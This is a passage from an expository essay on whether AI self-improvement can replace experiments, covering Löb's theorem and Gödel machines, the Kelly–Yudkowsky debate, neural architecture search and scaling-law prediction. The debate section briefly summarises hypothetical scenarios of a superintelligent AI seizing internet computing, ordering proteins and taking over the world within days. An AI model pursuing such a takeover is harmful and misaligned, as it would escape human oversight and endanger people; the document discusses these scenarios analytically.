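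Step 2 fails. If *T* could prove that all its theorems are true, it could prove that 0 = 1 is not one of them, and therefore that it is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem extends this from 0 = 1 to every statement. It shows that *T* can prove "if *T* proves P, then P is true" only when *T* can already prove P. Here, P is the claim that a given action is at least as good as the successor's default. To trust the successor's proofs about every possible action, the agent would first have to prove that every action is at least as good as the default, which would mean that the default is the worst option available.

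The agent therefore can't use this argument to approve even an obviously safe successor. Limits on its memory and speed don't necessarily remove the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources existed by 2016.

Adding an axiom that the successor's proofs are reliable creates a worse problem. Suppose the agent's only goal is for somebody to press a certain button eventually. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is acceptable. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

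They also describe partial solutions. An agent can use a stronger theory than its successor's, but the theory then gets weaker with each rewrite, so an agent that starts with the seventh theory in such a series can justify only seven rewrites. Another construction allows unlimited rewrites, but only for claims that some computer-checkable condition holds at every time step, such as the AI not having destroyed the world by then. Fallenstein and Soares showed that some agents maximising long-run reward can use this construction, but they still regarded the general problem as open.

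They argue that the obstacle affects Gödel machines directly. A Gödel machine can't prove that it, or another machine using the same theory, is consistent. An inconsistent machine can prove anything, so by luck it might prove that the best possible policy is good and adopt it. Since the Gödel machine can't rule out that it is inconsistent, it can't prove that switching to a candidate is strictly better than staying as it is.

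If Fallenstein and Soares are right, this applies even to one of Schmidhuber's simplest examples, a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. His optimality theorem would still hold, because it only covers what happens after the machine proves a target theorem, but a machine that can never prove one would never improve.

The obstacle comes from requiring a proof that the successor's reasoning is reliable. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketch basic positive results for such agents. But Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system designed to avoid the obstacle still ran into a version of the procrastination paradox. The obstacle is a bigger problem for the Gödel machine than for less formal arguments that a successor is better.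 It doesn't prevent testing a successor, since a test doesn't require a proof that the successor's logic is sound.

Even without the obstacle, it would be hard to predict how well a smarter successor would do. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares, states what they call the Vingean principle. A system can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because it would then already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor more abstractly. Deep Blue's programmers could tell from its code that the chess computer was searching for winning moves, but they couldn't predict those moves in detail without being equally good at chess. To find out whether a change had made it play better, they would normally have had to let it play.

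### What a proof can cover

Matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing in a neural network, shows what proof can and can't do for AI design. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. If one 2 × 2 matrix has rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) and another has rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*), the top right entry of their product is *af* + *bh*. The ordinary method needs two multiplications for each entry, or eight for all four.

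In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. It computes the top right entry as

> *a*(*f* − *h*) + (*a* + *b*)*h* = *af* − *ah* + *ah* + *bh* = *af* + *bh*

The method saves a multiplication overall by reusing each of the two products on the left in computing another entry. A few more lines of algebra confirm the other three entries. This proves the method correct for every choice of numbers, whereas tests could cover only some of them.

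The same method works on larger matrices if we divide them into blocks, divide those blocks again, and continue down to single numbers. For two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the exact counts are as follows:

| Operations (billions) | Ordinary method | Strassen's method |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications | 1.07 | 0.28 |
| Additions and subtractions | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Total | 2.15 | 1.97 |

Strassen's method needs just over a quarter as many multiplications as the standard method, but only 8% fewer operations in total. Whether it is faster depends on how quickly a particular chip performs each operation and moves numbers in and out of memory. Engineers normally find out by timing it. A Gödel machine could in principle prove the running time from a complete enough description of the chip, but somebody would have to check that description against the real chip.

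The claim "this network will reason better after training" is much further from proof. There is no known formal statement of what it means to reason better across all the problems people might give a network. Schmidhuber's goal formula doesn't need a definition of good reasoning, because it can count rewards that arrive from outside. But a proof would then need axioms about when those rewards will arrive, such as which answers users will find helpful, and that knowledge is missing too.

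Researchers can write down a narrower claim, such as that after a specified training run the network will answer at least 450 of 500 listed questions correctly. If they fix every detail, including the random choices made in training, the claim is about a finite computation, so in principle someone could prove or disprove it by writing out every step. But that means doing all the work of the training run, which is the test they hoped to avoid. For large networks, nobody knows a general way to prove such a claim with much less work. Even a proof would not establish that the network reasons better on other problems.

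Proofs can still exclude some bad candidates. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes that language models suggest changes to a system, with proofs that a small trusted program checks. The proofs are written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics. In Amin's example, the system runs simple programs and can change its own rules for running them. One change gives a meaning to expressions that start with a number, so that (2 3 4) produces 24, while (+ 1 2) still produces 3. The checker accepts this change but rejects one that would double every numerical result. The accepted proof shows that the change preserves the behaviour of existing programs, but not that the new rule is worth having.

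A checker of this kind reduces testing by removing candidates that would break something. Chen and colleagues rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable signal of improvement and a system's unaided judgement of itself as the least reliable, and they observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal is more reliable. But most changes to AI systems have no formal specification for a checker to use. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical systems have dropped the Gödel machine's requirement of proof, and the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead.

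Finding proofs has since become much easier. When Schmidhuber was writing, a common objection was that AI systems couldn't prove nontrivial theorems without human help. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in the formal language Lean, although people first had to translate the problems into Lean. By October 2026 AI systems were producing many machine-checked proofs.

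Systems like these could make it practical to prove many more algorithms correct, as well as more changes of the kind Amin describes. They would also reduce the computation needed for proof search, which was one of the Gödel machine's main practical problems. But even an excellent mathematician could not prove that a training method will produce a better network without a precise definition of "better" and reliable premises about how training works. For now, researchers learn most of what they know about training by training networks and measuring the results.

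## 2008 to 2024: the dispute over whether thinking can replace experiments

Even without a proof, a good enough reasoner might work out from existing knowledge that a new design will succeed. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued against this idea in 2008 in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He had in mind a story in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design proteins in a few more hours, orders some from laboratories by email, and two days later has the beginnings of an advanced nanotechnology. Kelly imagined an AI of this kind appearing on 12 February 2045 and concluded that "not much" would happen the next day.

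Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI has argued the other side at greatest length. He thinks a superintelligence could do a great deal in a few days. He and Kelly are often talking about different things, even where they seem to contradict each other. Kelly mostly argues that science needs experiments and that experiments are slow, while Yudkowsky mostly argues that a better reasoner would need fewer of them. Progress could be fast if a designer needed no tests, only a few, or many that each finished quickly.

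### Cells, colliders and simulations

Kelly writes that no intelligence could discover how cells age by reading and contemplating all the scientific literature, or get from past experiments on nuclear fission to working fusion in a day. He argues that without a particle collider, physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up the metabolism of a cell. He accepts that AI will accelerate science, and he expects it to generate questions that no human would ask.

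The collider example overstates a good point. Nobody can deduce a fact that leaves no trace in existing data, but those data often contain more than anyone has noticed. Albert Einstein worked out special relativity while he was a patent clerk, using other people's measurements and theories. *Think Twice* (2013), a blog post replying to Kelly, gives some older examples. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the technology to make hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. People had lenses for more than 2,000 years before anyone built a microscope. Someone more ingenious could have thought of these inventions much sooner, but would still have had to build a balloon to be sure it flew.

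An AI could also experiment inside a simulation. One reader of *Thinkism* objected that once a model captures a large part of reality, experimenting on the model is a form of thinking. In a 2017 essay on what he considers the myth of superhuman AI, Kelly argues that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that people still have to check it against the real thing at normal speed. He accepts that simplified simulations help to pick out the most promising paths.

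These limits are less strict than they sound. Astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse a century ahead in moments, using a model that leaves out nearly everything about the Moon except its mass, position and motion, because the rest hardly affects the answer. They can check the model against records of past eclipses instead of waiting a century. But it took centuries of observation to learn what they could safely ignore, and old records only help with situations like those that have already occurred. Nobody yet knows which details matter in an ageing cell.

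AI design differs from Kelly's examples because the candidate is itself a program, so running it on a computer is a real test that doesn't have to wait for an organism's metabolism. But Kelly's first limit still applies to small-scale runs, because they leave out the size of the full system.

### What a falling apple reveals

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story about how much strong reasoners could learn from very little data. On an alternative Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one a second, and each flicker carries one bit. The message stops after seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell.

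After years of analysis, two main theories remain. In one, the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step according to simple rules. Ten years later a second grid starts to arrive, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and none of the leading automaton theories. After the third grid, physicists have to revise their laws of motion for the objects. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as the physicists expect.

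Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third video frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

He accepts that the counting limit on yes-or-no answers applies here too, so each additional bit of data can eliminate, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities. But this limit still allows a great many possibilities to be eliminated, because the first grid alone has over four million bits, although many are redundant.

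In the story, however, thinking alone doesn't settle which theory is right. Brilliant physicists spend ten years unable to rule out either of two theories, and then about two minutes of new data counts heavily against one of them. They never run an experiment, but each new grid tests their theories, which predict what it should look like. Later they learn from experiments the aliens ran by reading the aliens' physics papers. To act in the aliens' world at a reasonable speed, they finally have to trick an alien into mixing some vials. The story illustrates a reasoner that needs far fewer observations than people do but still needs some.

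The claim about the apple is more extreme. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (titotal, 2023), by a computational physicist writing under a pen name, disputes it in detail. Three frames are just enough to calculate an acceleration, but too few to check that it is constant, and they don't show what causes it. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by masses attracting each other, one would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture.

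Filming two apples wouldn't help. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each one about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives roughly a tenth of that distance because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between two balls, Henry Cavendish had to use a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind. A video of an apple also contains none of the evidence that favoured general relativity over Newton's theory, which came from tiny discrepancies in the orbit of Mercury and from starlight bending near the Sun.

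titotal also illustrates the post with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither theory of gravity, so nobody could have deduced either theory from the pictures.

This criticism addresses a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would think general relativity fairly likely, but he wrote only that it would consider the theory. A reasoner that worked through all the simple mathematical theories would eventually reach general relativity, even without the apple, but it wouldn't yet know that the theory was true. Similarly, an AI designer might think of an excellent design early on but be unable to tell it from thousands of others. titotal agrees that an AI with the same information could have found the laws of physics much faster than people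 did, but not without the experiments.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) makes a similar point using a mathematical model of a reasoner that updates its probabilities as evidence arrives. It finds important limits on how far such a reasoner can improve its predictions by modifying itself, and concludes that policy should focus on who can store and access data. A commenter on the paper replied that a limit far above human ability would leave plenty of room for self-improvement. That is correct, so showing that a limit exists does little to resolve the dispute unless someone can estimate where it is. For AI design, the estimate depends on how much a more capable system could still learn from the records of past experiments.

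### How many tests a better designer needs

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence develops only together with a body and an environment. Improving the brain alone would therefore do little, much as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does little for its output. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that any general learner needs some experience of a particular problem, but argued that it could need very little, such as three days of it instead of three decades.

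He illustrates this with a coin. Suppose an observer knows only that a coin has some fixed chance of landing heads, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the observer should use Laplace's rule of succession:

> probability that the next flip is heads = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a 5/6 probability of heads on the next flip. If the coin really lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate gets close to 73% within a couple of hundred flips. An observer who knew the coin's bias in advance would need no flips. Prior knowledge therefore replaces observations, but an observer without it can often catch up fairly quickly.

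The same example shows a limit on what intelligence can do. After 200 flips, the estimate still has a typical error of about three percentage points, and no amount of intelligence could improve it much using only those flips. Reducing the error to 0.3 points would take either 20,000 flips, which is 100 times as many, or a different source of information, perhaps an exact measurement of the coin's shape. AI researchers face the same problem when two training methods differ by less than the random variation between runs.

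Yudkowsky's main evidence that better designers need fewer tests is a comparison between engineers and evolution. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, takes two formulas from population genetics. If a mutation raises fitness by a fraction *s* in a population of *N* individuals, then

> chance that it ever spreads to the whole population ≈ 2*s*
>
> generations it takes if it does ≈ 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

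A mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading, so it has to arise about 17 times on average before it does. In a population of 500,000, it then takes 875 generations to spread to every member. An engineer who finds a 3% improvement can put it into every new model straight away.

Evolution also can't plan ahead. If part B is useful only to an organism that already has part A, there is little selection for B until A is common. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are extremely rare in living things, although ATP synthase, a molecule in cells, has one. A partly formed wheel is rarely useful, so gradual selection almost never produces a complete one. Engineers can imagine the whole wheel and correct its faults in their heads. Yudkowsky concludes that improving a design should be no harder for engineers than it was for evolution, and he expects advanced AI to be better at it than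 engineers are.

This is good evidence that foresight reduces the number of tests needed, but engineers still test their wheels. The comparison also exaggerates how badly a genetic algorithm would do. Much of evolution's slowness comes from losing good mutations by chance and spreading the rest through births and deaths. A genetic algorithm can keep its best candidate and copy it, so it mainly lacks foresight.

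Chess gives some idea of how much foresight helps. Yudkowsky notes that Garry Kasparov could compete with Deep Blue while considering about two moves a second. Deep Blue considered two billion a second according to Yudkowsky, though the usual figure is 200 million positions. Even on the lower figure, Kasparov considered only a hundred-millionth as many. But he knew the rules exactly and had already played and studied a great many games, advantages that a designer may lack.

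Past experience matters just as much in an example from *Think Twice*. Half the people in one study recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was only six pixels by seven, or about 168 bits of information. This is less surprising than it looks, because choosing one face from a million takes only 20 bits, and the people who recognised Napoleon had seen him before. Someone who already knows the possibilities can learn a lot from new observations. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. That could be true, but these examples don't show it for subjects where nobody has much experience.

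### How long each test takes

*Think Twice* accepts that people or machines will have to check models against physical experiments. It disagrees with Kelly mainly about speed. It proposes running experiments faster, getting more information from each, running many at once and choosing them better. One laboratory robot was already testing 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. *Think Twice* also estimates that innovation went three to four times faster during the Second World War than before it, though this is a rough guess, and engineers had working radar before the war began.

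When each experiment depends on the last, as each generation does in a genetic algorithm, extra equipment can't shorten the series. If a drug takes a year to show an effect on how mice age, ten successive rounds of trials take ten years, however many trials each round contains. Kelly's argument is strongest for experiments like these.

Yudkowsky agrees that equipment limits some fields. He writes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. But he observes that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, and infers that thinking limits most fields more than equipment does. That inference is too quick, because cell cultures keep growing after the biologists go home, and AI developers leave training runs going overnight. By Yudkowsky's own criterion, research that depends on large training runs is more like astronomy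 than like work in a laboratory that sits idle at night.

He adds that an AI held back by slow equipment would invest in faster equipment, although building it would take time. He expects the total delay to look short from outside. In a footnote, he imagines an AI that took over the world in four days complaining that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its proteins to arrive, which means it would think almost two million times as fast as a person. The same footnote describes many parallel efforts, "most of which fail", and an AI that learns from the results of distant experiments. So even Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion involves trial and error, and he disagrees with Kelly mainly about whether the waiting would last days or decades.

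Protein research has since provided some evidence. Yudkowsky thought that if an AI could predict the structures of proteins by thinking alone, molecular nanotechnology might follow very soon. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold replaced much laboratory work, but it learned from structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Molecular nanotechnology had not followed by late 2026. Yudkowsky was writing about a much more capable AI, so this doesn't refute him, but it does show that predicting structures wasn't the only obstacle.

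Yudkowsky's favourite example in the MIRI reply is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it went from knowing only the rules to playing far better than any human. He uses it to show that a learner may not need much time to gain experience, but AlphaGo Zero still needed a huge amount of experience. DeepMind reported 4.9 million games over the three days, about 19 a second. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to match that. AlphaGo Zero is therefore an example of very fast testing. A computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly, so the simulation left nothing out and Kelly's doubts about models don't apply.

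### Sped-up researchers and slow computers

Kelly's 2017 essay extends his argument to AI itself. He writes that thinking about intelligence isn't enough to produce new levels of it, and that inventing better minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error. This fairly describes how people have developed AI so far. But all his examples of slow experiments come from biology and physics, and he doesn't estimate how long AI experiments would take.

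Chollet claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky replied by imagining AI researchers who could think 1,000 times faster and had access to computers, but not to new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might go 50 times faster. He also guessed that giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold.

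These guesses are hard to reconcile if research simply alternates between thinking and waiting for computers. A 50-fold gain from faster thinking would mean that waiting takes up about 2% of the time, so faster processors would speed up progress by only about 2%. A fivefold gain from faster processors would mean that waiting takes up about 80% of the time, as in the earlier example of a ten-day cycle, where instant thinking made research only 1.25 times as fast.

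Yudkowsky replies that sped-up researchers would switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner and use less computing power. The size of the gain depends on how much they could learn from such experiments, which neither he nor Chollet tried to estimate. A gain of something like 50 times is possible if small experiments are reliable guides to large systems, but otherwise the researchers would spend most of their time waiting.

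An AI designer is also hard to test because its most important ability is designing better AI. Testing that ability directly means building the system it designs, then testing that system's ability to design better AI, and so on without end. Testers can avoid this by using other tasks, such as programming problems whose solutions they can check. This works only if systems that do well on those tasks are also good at designing AI, which testers can check by comparing the scores of past systems with what those systems went on to design.

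Experiments could settle several of the other disagreements, at least for existing systems. Researchers could give weaker and stronger designers the same problem and count how many tests each needs per improvement, as they began to do after 2023 with language models that propose programs. They could hide the results of finished experiments and see how well an AI predicts them. They could also give one team more computing power and another more or faster researchers, and compare how much each speeds up. To test a version of the claim about the apple, they could make videos of worlds with invented physical laws, show them to an AI that has never seen a physics textbook, and count the frames it needs before it predicts correctly.

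## 2016 to 2025: when each test became a training run

By 2016 programs had begun to design neural networks, so researchers could start comparing better and worse designers of AI. In neural architecture search, a program proposes the layout of a network, meaning how many layers it has, what each layer computes and which layers feed into which. Nobody can tell from the layout how well the network will work, so for each test the program has to train the network, often for hours, and then measure how often it gives the right answer.

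*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) made the method widely known. Its designer, called the controller, was itself a small neural network. One of the controller's tasks was to design a network to classify the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

1. The controller describes a network one choice at a time, such as the size and number of the filters in each layer.
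2. The program builds that network, trains it with 50 passes through 45,000 photographs and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others.
3. If the network did better than the recent average, the program adjusts the controller to make those choices more likely. If it did worse, the program makes them less likely.

This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. After testing 12,800 networks, Zoph and Le enlarged the best design and got an error rate of 3.65%. The best human design of a similar kind had an error rate of 3.74%, although a more refined version of that human design reached 3.46%.

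The search used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues later reported in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) that it took 28 days, and a survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), gives three to four weeks. Running 800 GPUs for 28 days amounts to 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single GPU, though the 2017 paper mislabels the figure as GPU-hours. If the 28 days refer to the CIFAR-10 search, each GPU trained only 16 networks in succession, at an average of 1.75 days each. The controller, which had two layers of 35 units, needed almost no time to propose a network, so testing took up nearly all of the month.

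Zoph and colleagues reduced the computation needed by searching for a small building block instead of a whole network. They tested blocks on CIFAR-10 as a proxy for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, then stacked copies of the best block into a bigger network for ImageNet. The search used 500 GPUs for four days. The resulting network classified 82.7% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design.

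### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) compared three ways to propose designs on equal terms: a reinforcement-learning controller like Zoph and Le's, an evolutionary algorithm, and random selection. They ran each method five times, and each run trained 20,000 small networks on 450 GPUs in about a week. The 15 runs add up to roughly 47,000 GPU-days, or about 130 years on one GPU.

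The evolutionary algorithm kept a population of 100 trained networks. It picked 25 at random, copied the most accurate of them, made one random change to the copy, trained it and added it to the population in place of the oldest member. A GPU that finished training one network could start on another immediately, whereas in ordinary genetic algorithms every machine has to wait for the slowest test in a generation.

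Evolution found accurate networks sooner than reinforcement learning did, but the two were about level by the end of the search. The evolved networks also needed less computing to run. Both methods beat random search, so learning from earlier results did give an advantage. Zoph and colleagues had already noticed that this advantage could be small, since random search did only slightly worse than their controller.

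Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, asked how much of the advantage over random search would remain if random search could use quick tests too. Earlier papers had often compared their methods with only a handful of random designs, sometimes just one. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing as DARTS, a leading method, and stopped training unpromising candidates early. This let them try over 300 designs on a language task and over 700 on CIFAR-10. They also ran random search with shared weights, a shortcut that DARTS relies on.

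The language task measures perplexity. A perplexity of 56 means that the network is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among 56 equally likely words. Lower is better in both columns:

| Method | Perplexity | Average error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, run again by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
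| Random search, shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| The same, repeated | 56.5 | 2.92% (average of six runs) |

On the language task, two runs of the same random method differed by a point, more than the gap between DARTS and either kind of random search. DARTS keeps a small lead on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent papers introducing new search methods had released everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Some of the reported advantages of clever proposers may therefore have been luck.

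This is a good reason not to assume that a more elaborate proposer has a much higher hit rate, but it's weak evidence about what a really intelligent designer could do. The people who set up these searches had already done much of the designing. Zoph and colleagues fixed the overall plan by hand and let their controller choose only among operations that were common in successful networks. Most designs drawn at random from such a collection are decent, so a better proposer has few bad candidates to avoid. A controller that starts from nothing and learns only from its own results also lacks the understanding that let Turing's mathematician cut 149 candidates to two.

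Cheaper tests made a much larger difference. Li and Talwalkar estimated what each kind of test cost per candidate:

| Kind of test | Language task | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 12 hours | 4 hours |
| Early stopping (average) | 9 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Shared weights (average) | 0.2 minutes | 0.8 minutes |

On the language task, early stopping takes 80 times less compute than full training, and sharing weights takes 3,600 times less. No proposer in these experiments improved the hit rate by nearly as much. The savings are useful only if the scores from these shortcuts identify the right candidates.

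### Shared weights

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another. In an ordinary search, the program trains a set of weights for each candidate, uses them to get one score and throws them away. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, keep them. They build one large network that contains every candidate, and the program selects a candidate by switching on only its connections. Each training step improves the weights of the active candidate, and other candidates that share those connections use the improved weights too. To score a candidate, the program switches it on and measures its performance with its current weights.

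"Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing" (2018) describes a search for a language network in a space of about 10¹⁵ designs, which took about ten hours on one GPU. The paper reports that its method reduced GPU-hours more than a thousandfold compared with Zoph and Le's.

The scores can mislead because the shared weights are a compromise. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing prevents any single design from reaching its best performance. A design that needs unusual weights will look worse than it is. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) compared rankings from shared weights with the true ones in a small space of 64 designs. The design that shared weights ranked first was really between 15th and 19th, which is better than the average rank of about 32 from picking at random, but still far from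 the best.

Pourchot, Ducarouge and Sigaud (2020), in *To Share or Not To Share*, tested the method on a far larger space. They used a catalogue of 423,000 networks that other researchers had already trained in full, so they could look up the true accuracy of any candidate. Scores from shared weights correlated decently with true accuracy, but choosing candidates by those scores rarely did significantly better than random search given the same time.

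This is surprising, because even a moderate correlation should help a lot. Suppose that proxy scores and true scores both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.6, and that a designer picks the candidate with the highest proxy score from 1,000. On average, its true score will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Random search would have to test about 24 candidates in full to do as well. If the correlation were 0.3, random search would need to test only about four.

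A possible explanation is that the correlation comes mostly from telling bad networks from reasonable ones. Random search already finds reasonable networks quickly, so a proxy is needed mainly to choose among the best few. It can be nearly useless for that even when its overall correlation is high. Pourchot and colleagues also found that sharing weights did not always help more in the spaces with better correlations.

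### Stopping early

Another way to save computing is to train every candidate a little and continue only with the promising ones. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applied a simple rule called successive halving to this problem. The program divides its budget equally among several rounds, and after each round it discards the worse half of the candidates. With 64 candidates, it takes six rounds to get down to one. If the first round gives each candidate one pass through the training data, the search goes like this:

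| Round | Candidates | Extra passes each | Total passes each | Cost of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 3 | 64 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 7 | 64 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 64 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 31 | 64 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 63 | 64 |

The whole search takes 384 passes. Giving all 64 candidates 63 passes would take 4,032, or 10.5 times as many, so halving is 10.5 times faster on a single machine. With 64 machines, halving saves no time, because the winner must still complete 63 passes.

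Its typical mistake is to discard a slow starter. Li and Talwalkar trained four designs from separate runs of DARTS on CIFAR-10 and compared their errors after 100 and 600 passes:

| Design | Error after 100 passes | Error after 600 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.63% | 2.92% |
| 2 | 7.67% | 2.77% |
| 3 | 8.38% | 3.00% |
| 4 | 7.51% | 3.05% |

Halving after 100 passes would have kept designs 1 and 4 and discarded design 2, the eventual winner. Design 4 went from first to last. Some of this is chance, since training the same design again typically changes the final error by about a tenth of a percentage point. But on the language task, the designs were still not in their final order after 300 of the 3,600 passes.

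### Scores without training

The methods that need the least computation don't train candidates at all. They build the network with random starting weights, pass one batch of data through it and calculate a score. One score measures how differently the untrained network responds to different pictures, on the theory that a network that responds to all of them the same way will have trouble learning to tell them apart. According to a later survey, also called *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), calculating these scores often takes less than five seconds per design.

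Researchers can also count a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers in it, and prefer the biggest network. The survey found this surprisingly competitive with the leading scores. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) found that across whole collections of designs, parameter count correlated with accuracy better than the more sophisticated scores did. Among the most accurate 5% of networks, however, several of those scores did better on some benchmarks. This fits the suspicion that a correlation over all candidates is a poor measure of how well a score separates the best ones.

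Combining scores has limited benefit because many of them measure nearly the same thing. *ZAPS* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.996 between a network's number of parameters and the number of calculations it performs. Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude in *CoRA-NAS* (2026) that no single score reliably beats the parameter count both when candidates differ in structure and when they differ in size.

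The most relevant reason Yang and colleagues give is that a score taken before training can't show how training will go. They therefore combine five scores and then correct the result by briefly training a sample of the candidates, using about 1% of the compute of full training. On a benchmark of image networks, the best design found this way had an accuracy of 73.32%, compared with 73.37% for the best available. The same approach did poorly on a collection of language networks with a very different structure. Even the good result therefore depended on some real training and on the scores being suited to the type of candidate.

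### Predicting a large model from small ones

For large language models, the usual proxy is a smaller model. Developers judge it mainly by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. As they increase the computing power used in training, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, called a scaling law:

> loss = *E* + *A* / *C*ᵇ

Here *C* is the training compute, *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and *A* and *b* are constants that developers estimate from small runs. Suppose three runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute end with losses of 3.40, 3.09 and 2.85. These fit the formula with *E* = 1.9, *A* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.1. Developers can then calculate, before starting a run with a million units, that it should reach a loss of 2.28.

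In March 2023 OpenAI reported that it had used this method to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. It made the prediction shortly after the full training run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

It's easy to overestimate what such a success means for testing, since OpenAI predicted only how one recipe would perform at a larger size. Choosing between two recipes takes much more precision, because the designer needs to know which curve will be lower at full size. In the example above, suppose that beyond 100 units the true value of *b* is 0.095 instead of 0.1. The final loss is then 2.29 or 2.30 instead of 2.28, so the prediction still looks excellent. But making up that difference would take about 1.6 times as much compute. Many real improvements to training are no bigger than that, so an error this small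 could make a useless change look good or hide a good one.

*DataDecide* (2025) measured how often small runs lead to the right choice of training text. The researchers trained models on 25 collections, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and tested all of them on ten tasks. They then checked how well the smaller models' results predicted which text would be best for the largest ones.

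Ranking the collections by the results of models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of pairs in the right order. If the amount of text shrinks in proportion to the model, a run of that size takes about 2% of the compute of a run with a billion parameters. The small runs are useful, since guessing would be right only half the time and a wrong choice between two nearly equal collections does little harm. But 25 collections make 300 pairs, so about 60 pairs would still be in the wrong order.

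None of the eight scaling-law methods that the researchers tried gave better decisions for the same compute than comparing models of one small size. A fitted curve uses more information, but it also magnifies the errors in the runs it is fitted to. How well the small runs predicted results also depended on the task. Results on MMLU, a set of exam questions, took much less compute to predict than results on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, was hard to predict at every size.

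A model with a billion parameters is small by the standards of leading developers. *DataDecide* shows how well runs at one small size predict runs about seven times larger, but not whether the same choices would be right for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.
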